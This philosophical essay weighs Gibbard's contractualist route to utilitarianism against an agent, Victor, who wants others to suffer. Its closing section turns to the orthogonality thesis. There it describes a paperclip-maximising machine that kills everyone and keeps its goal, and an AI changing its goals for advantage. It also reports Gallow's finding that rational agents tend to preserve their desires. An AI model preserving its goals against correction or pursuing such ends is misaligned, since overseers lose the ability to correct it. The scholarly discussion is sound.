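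Enemies usually have a reason to settle because fighting harms both. Ruth and Victor don't, since every outcome that is bad for one is good for the other. If Victor could force Ruth down to 0.2, he would have 0.8 and would turn down any treaty that gave him less. A treaty could at most confirm what each could get by fighting.

Now suppose the one thing they both care about is an old library, which is on fire and which they can save only by working together. Its survival is worth an extra 0.2 to each of them, whatever else happens. If they save it and change nothing else, both go from 0.5 to 0.7.

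They could also make the library part of a larger bargain, in which Victor demands some extra suffering as the price of his help. Any deal that saves the library and leaves *u* between 0.3 and 0.7 is at least as good for both of them as letting it burn. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If *x* is the change in *u*, Ruth gains 0.2 + *x* and Victor gains 0.2 − *x*, so the product is

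(0.2 + *x*)(0.2 − *x*) = 0.04 − *x*²

This is largest when *x* = 0, so on Nash's proposal they should save the library and leave everyone else's suffering as it is. Adding their utilities with equal weights also favours saving the library, but the total is 1.4 whether other people then flourish or suffer. Both methods can be used to work out what the two agents can gain by cooperating, but neither gives a reason to prefer Ruth's end to Victor's.

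Bargaining also favours its starting point. In Gibbard's example of Ida and Jay, Ida gains 4 and Jay loses 2 when they move from state B to state A, so Jay might complain that others are sacrificing him for Ida's benefit. But if they start in A, Ida loses 4 by moving to B, and she can make the same complaint. People's intuitions about such cases are strong but depend heavily on how the case is presented. Someone who has been given a coffee mug will often refuse to swap it for a chocolate bar, though he would have refused the opposite swap if he had been given the chocolate. If the world were already as Victor wants it, bargaining from the status quo would keep it that way.

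Gibbard suggests that people could reasonably reject an ethos of "to each according to his bargaining position". Ruth would agree. Victor might too when he is the weaker party, but only because he would get more under some other rule.

### What Gibbard takes from Harsanyi

In his second and third Tanner Lectures, published in the book *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008), Gibbard starts from the aim of living with others on terms nobody could reasonably reject, a phrase he takes from Scanlon, and tries to show that this aim leads to something like utilitarianism. He addresses people who at least vaguely share it.

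He begins with the father on the riverbank, but supposes that two fathers made an agreement before the accident, when neither knew which of them would be there. The man on the bank can save either one of his own children or both of the absent father's. If they agree that he should save his own, each father has an even chance of losing two children, whereas if they agree that he should save as many as he can, each has an even chance of losing one. The impartial rule therefore gives each father better prospects, however much more he cares about his own children.

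Harsanyi's other theorem generalises this. Suppose someone chooses rules for a society of fixed size, with an equal chance of being any of its members. If her preferences are coherent, she will choose the rules with the highest total utility, where each person's utility represents how she would rank outcomes if she were that person. So when somebody objects to such a rule, the others can tell him that he would have agreed to it for his own benefit before he knew who he would be.

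This reply works better against Victor than one might expect. In a society of ten where one member may torture the other nine, he would have a nine in ten chance of being a victim. He hates being in pain, so if he chose rules purely for his own benefit, he would vote against torture. But he has no reason to choose that way, because he wants people to suffer whether or not he gains by it.

Gibbard finds the same difficulty in Ida and Jay's much milder disagreement about her funeral. In state A she gets the big funeral, which accounts for 4 of her 9 units of utility. Jay gives the funeral no weight, so he values being Ida in state A at 5. Suppose each has an even chance of being either person. Ida then expects (9 + 1)/2 = 5 from state A and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 from state B, while Jay expects (5 + 1)/2 = 3 from A and 4 from B. She would have chosen A and he would have chosen B, so neither can tell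 the other "you would have agreed".

Ruth and Victor wouldn't agree even if neither knew which of the two they would be, so ignorance doesn't reconcile them either. Ruth would still rank outcomes by *u* and Victor by 1 − *u*, whoever they turned out to be. If we instead required them to adopt the utilities of the person they turned out to be, each would expect ½*u* + ½(1 − *u*) = ½ from every outcome and have no basis for choosing among them.

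In the third lecture Gibbard tries to do without a prior notion of a person's benefit. He supposes that each member of a society follows a "goal-scale", which covers everything she is to aim at under the society's rules, including the allowances she makes for others. If these scales differ, people who each follow their own can all do worse, by those same scales, than if they had shared one. This can happen to two fathers who each put their own children first. Gibbard calls such an arrangement self-frustrating and thinks anybody could reasonably reject it as wasteful.

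He uses a graph to explain the connection with weighted sums. Each possible arrangement is a point whose coordinates are its scores on the two people's goal-scales. If people can also choose lotteries between arrangements, the points fill a region with no dents. The arrangements that waste nothing lie along its upper right edge. The slope of a straight line that just touches the edge at one of these points gives weights for which that arrangement has the highest weighted sum. People who want to avoid waste could therefore adopt that sum as a common goal.

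For Ruth and Victor, without the library, the whole region is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every point on it is efficient, since any move along the line makes one of them worse off. The slope gives only equal positive weights, which tie every outcome. More importantly, they can't frustrate themselves by pursuing separate goals, because they would never both have preferred an alternative. Gibbard's complaint applies only to people who could gain from each other. Once the library is on fire, the complaint applies to Ruth and Victor too, but only as a reason to put out the fire.

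Gibbard acknowledges assuming that everyone keeps the agreement, knows that everyone else will, and assigns the same probabilities. Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee success without coordination. In his dissertation he imagined a village of perfect utilitarians threatened by a boulder. Each rescues as many children and possessions as possible, when together they could have pushed the boulder harmlessly down the other side of the hill. He also says that coherence doesn't require the common goal to be a sum of what is good for each person, since people might agree to promote something impersonal, such as the diversity of species.

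The most important assumption here is that the parties already want to live on terms others could accept. Victor lacks this aim, though he can follow every step of Gibbard's argument. Like the political philosopher John Rawls, Gibbard also asks only how to live with people whose views are reasonable, and he suggests that calling a view reasonable means being willing to accommodate it. Ruth can decline to accommodate Victor's view. She and others like her could then agree on rules among themselves and treat him as someone they need protection from.

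### Rosati's criticism and Gibbard's reply

Rosati, in *Gibbard on Reconciling Our Aims* (2022), doubts that the argument should persuade even well-meaning people unless they are already utilitarians. She imagines someone who chooses rules for her own sake without knowing who she will be. This person might want her basic needs met and, beyond that, a chance to acquire more or the freedom to explore her interests. She might also want to forbid certain trade-offs between people, even where they would raise the total. Rosati adds that people care about justice and desert as well as benefit. She suspects that Gibbard has built his conclusions into his starting point, much as critics accused Rawls of doing with the "original position", an imaginary situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it.

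Gibbard has a good answer to the point about basic needs. Suppose this chooser gets a utility of 0 from no income, 10 from £20,000 and 12 from £60,000. If everyone gets £20,000, her expected utility is 10. If half get £60,000 and half get nothing, it is only 6, although the average income is higher. These utilities already reflect her preference for a secure minimum, so by choosing it she also chooses the higher total utility. Gibbard makes this point about Rawls in his *Reply to Commentators*. Rawls's choosers care very little about what they might gain above a guaranteed minimum, and a utilitarian who accepts that description of them will also favour a high degree of economic equality.

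He also says he meant an indirect utilitarianism, which assesses a society's moral rules by total benefit and doesn't tell people to maximise it in every act. He half remembers cutting a paragraph that said so when he shortened the lectures. He accepts Rosati's description of him as contractarian in method and utilitarian in his conclusions, but says it is essentially true of Rawls too. He thinks anyone convinced by Rawls should also be convinced by Harsanyi.

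This leaves the chooser who forbids a trade-off however much everyone else would gain from it. She violates the continuity axiom if she would refuse even the tiniest risk of being on the losing side. If she refuses because she thinks the trade-off is unjust, she violates no axiom, but she isn't choosing only for her own benefit. Gibbard would have to show why she should choose only for her own benefit, and Harsanyi's theorem can't help him do that. I think Rosati's criticism succeeds here.

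Rosati also suspects that Gibbard's account is circular. He says that to live on terms that nobody could reasonably reject is to promote the total good of people, but also that settling what a person's good is means settling how to live on such terms. Rosati thinks the planning has to rest on something that isn't a plan, and points to the facts that human beings need nurture, feel pain and value their ties to one another. Gibbard agrees that pleasure and pain belong in any account of a person's good, but doubts that biology settles the rest. People who agree about all the biology still disagree about whether a man is better off for the thrill of a discovery he only thinks he has made, and whether helping someone's children after his death does him any good.

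Neither of them offers Ruth a new argument against Victor. Gibbard agrees with Rawls that sympathy is too weak to make people just and that the stronger motive is a willingness to do one's part when others do theirs. Ruth therefore owes Victor nothing under a scheme he won't join. Victor has little reason to join a scheme designed to give people good lives.

### Artificial agents

Writers on artificial intelligence similarly separate how well an agent reasons from what it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis in 2012. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes his claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The standard example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips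 as possible.

They distinguish a strong version, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. They reject the strong version because an agent surrounded by powerful rivals may do better by visibly changing what it wants. Suppose a machine promises Alice a reward for cooperating. She refuses because she can foresee that it will gain nothing by paying once she has cooperated. If it could make itself hate breaking promises, and show her that it had, both would benefit. Under fierce enough competition, such agents might end up with nearly the same goals. But each would have changed its goal because doing so served the old one, which is no sign that the old goal was mistaken.

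Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a machine better than human beings in virtually every domain would also be better at ethics, and so would see that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could reflect on its goal, but would need some criterion for a better one. Until its goal changes, it will judge every goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and keeping the present goal will nearly always result in the most. He concedes that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever discovers them will act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold.

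Other critics would define intelligence to include questioning one's final goals. Victor could pass that test by questioning his final goal and reaffirming it, unless the definition also specified which answers were intelligent.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) represents ignorance about a future machine's goals by supposing that its utility function is drawn at random. Gallow finds that rational choice still tends to favour preserving one's desires and keeping one's options open. Using a random draw to represent ignorance doesn't imply that all the goals the machine might have are equally good.

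The orthogonality thesis likewise concerns which agents are possible. Someone who accepts it can agree with Parfit that the paperclip machine would be ignoring decisive reasons, or can condemn its goal on the basis of her own plan, as Gibbard would. Häggström doubts that there are objective moral truths, but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.
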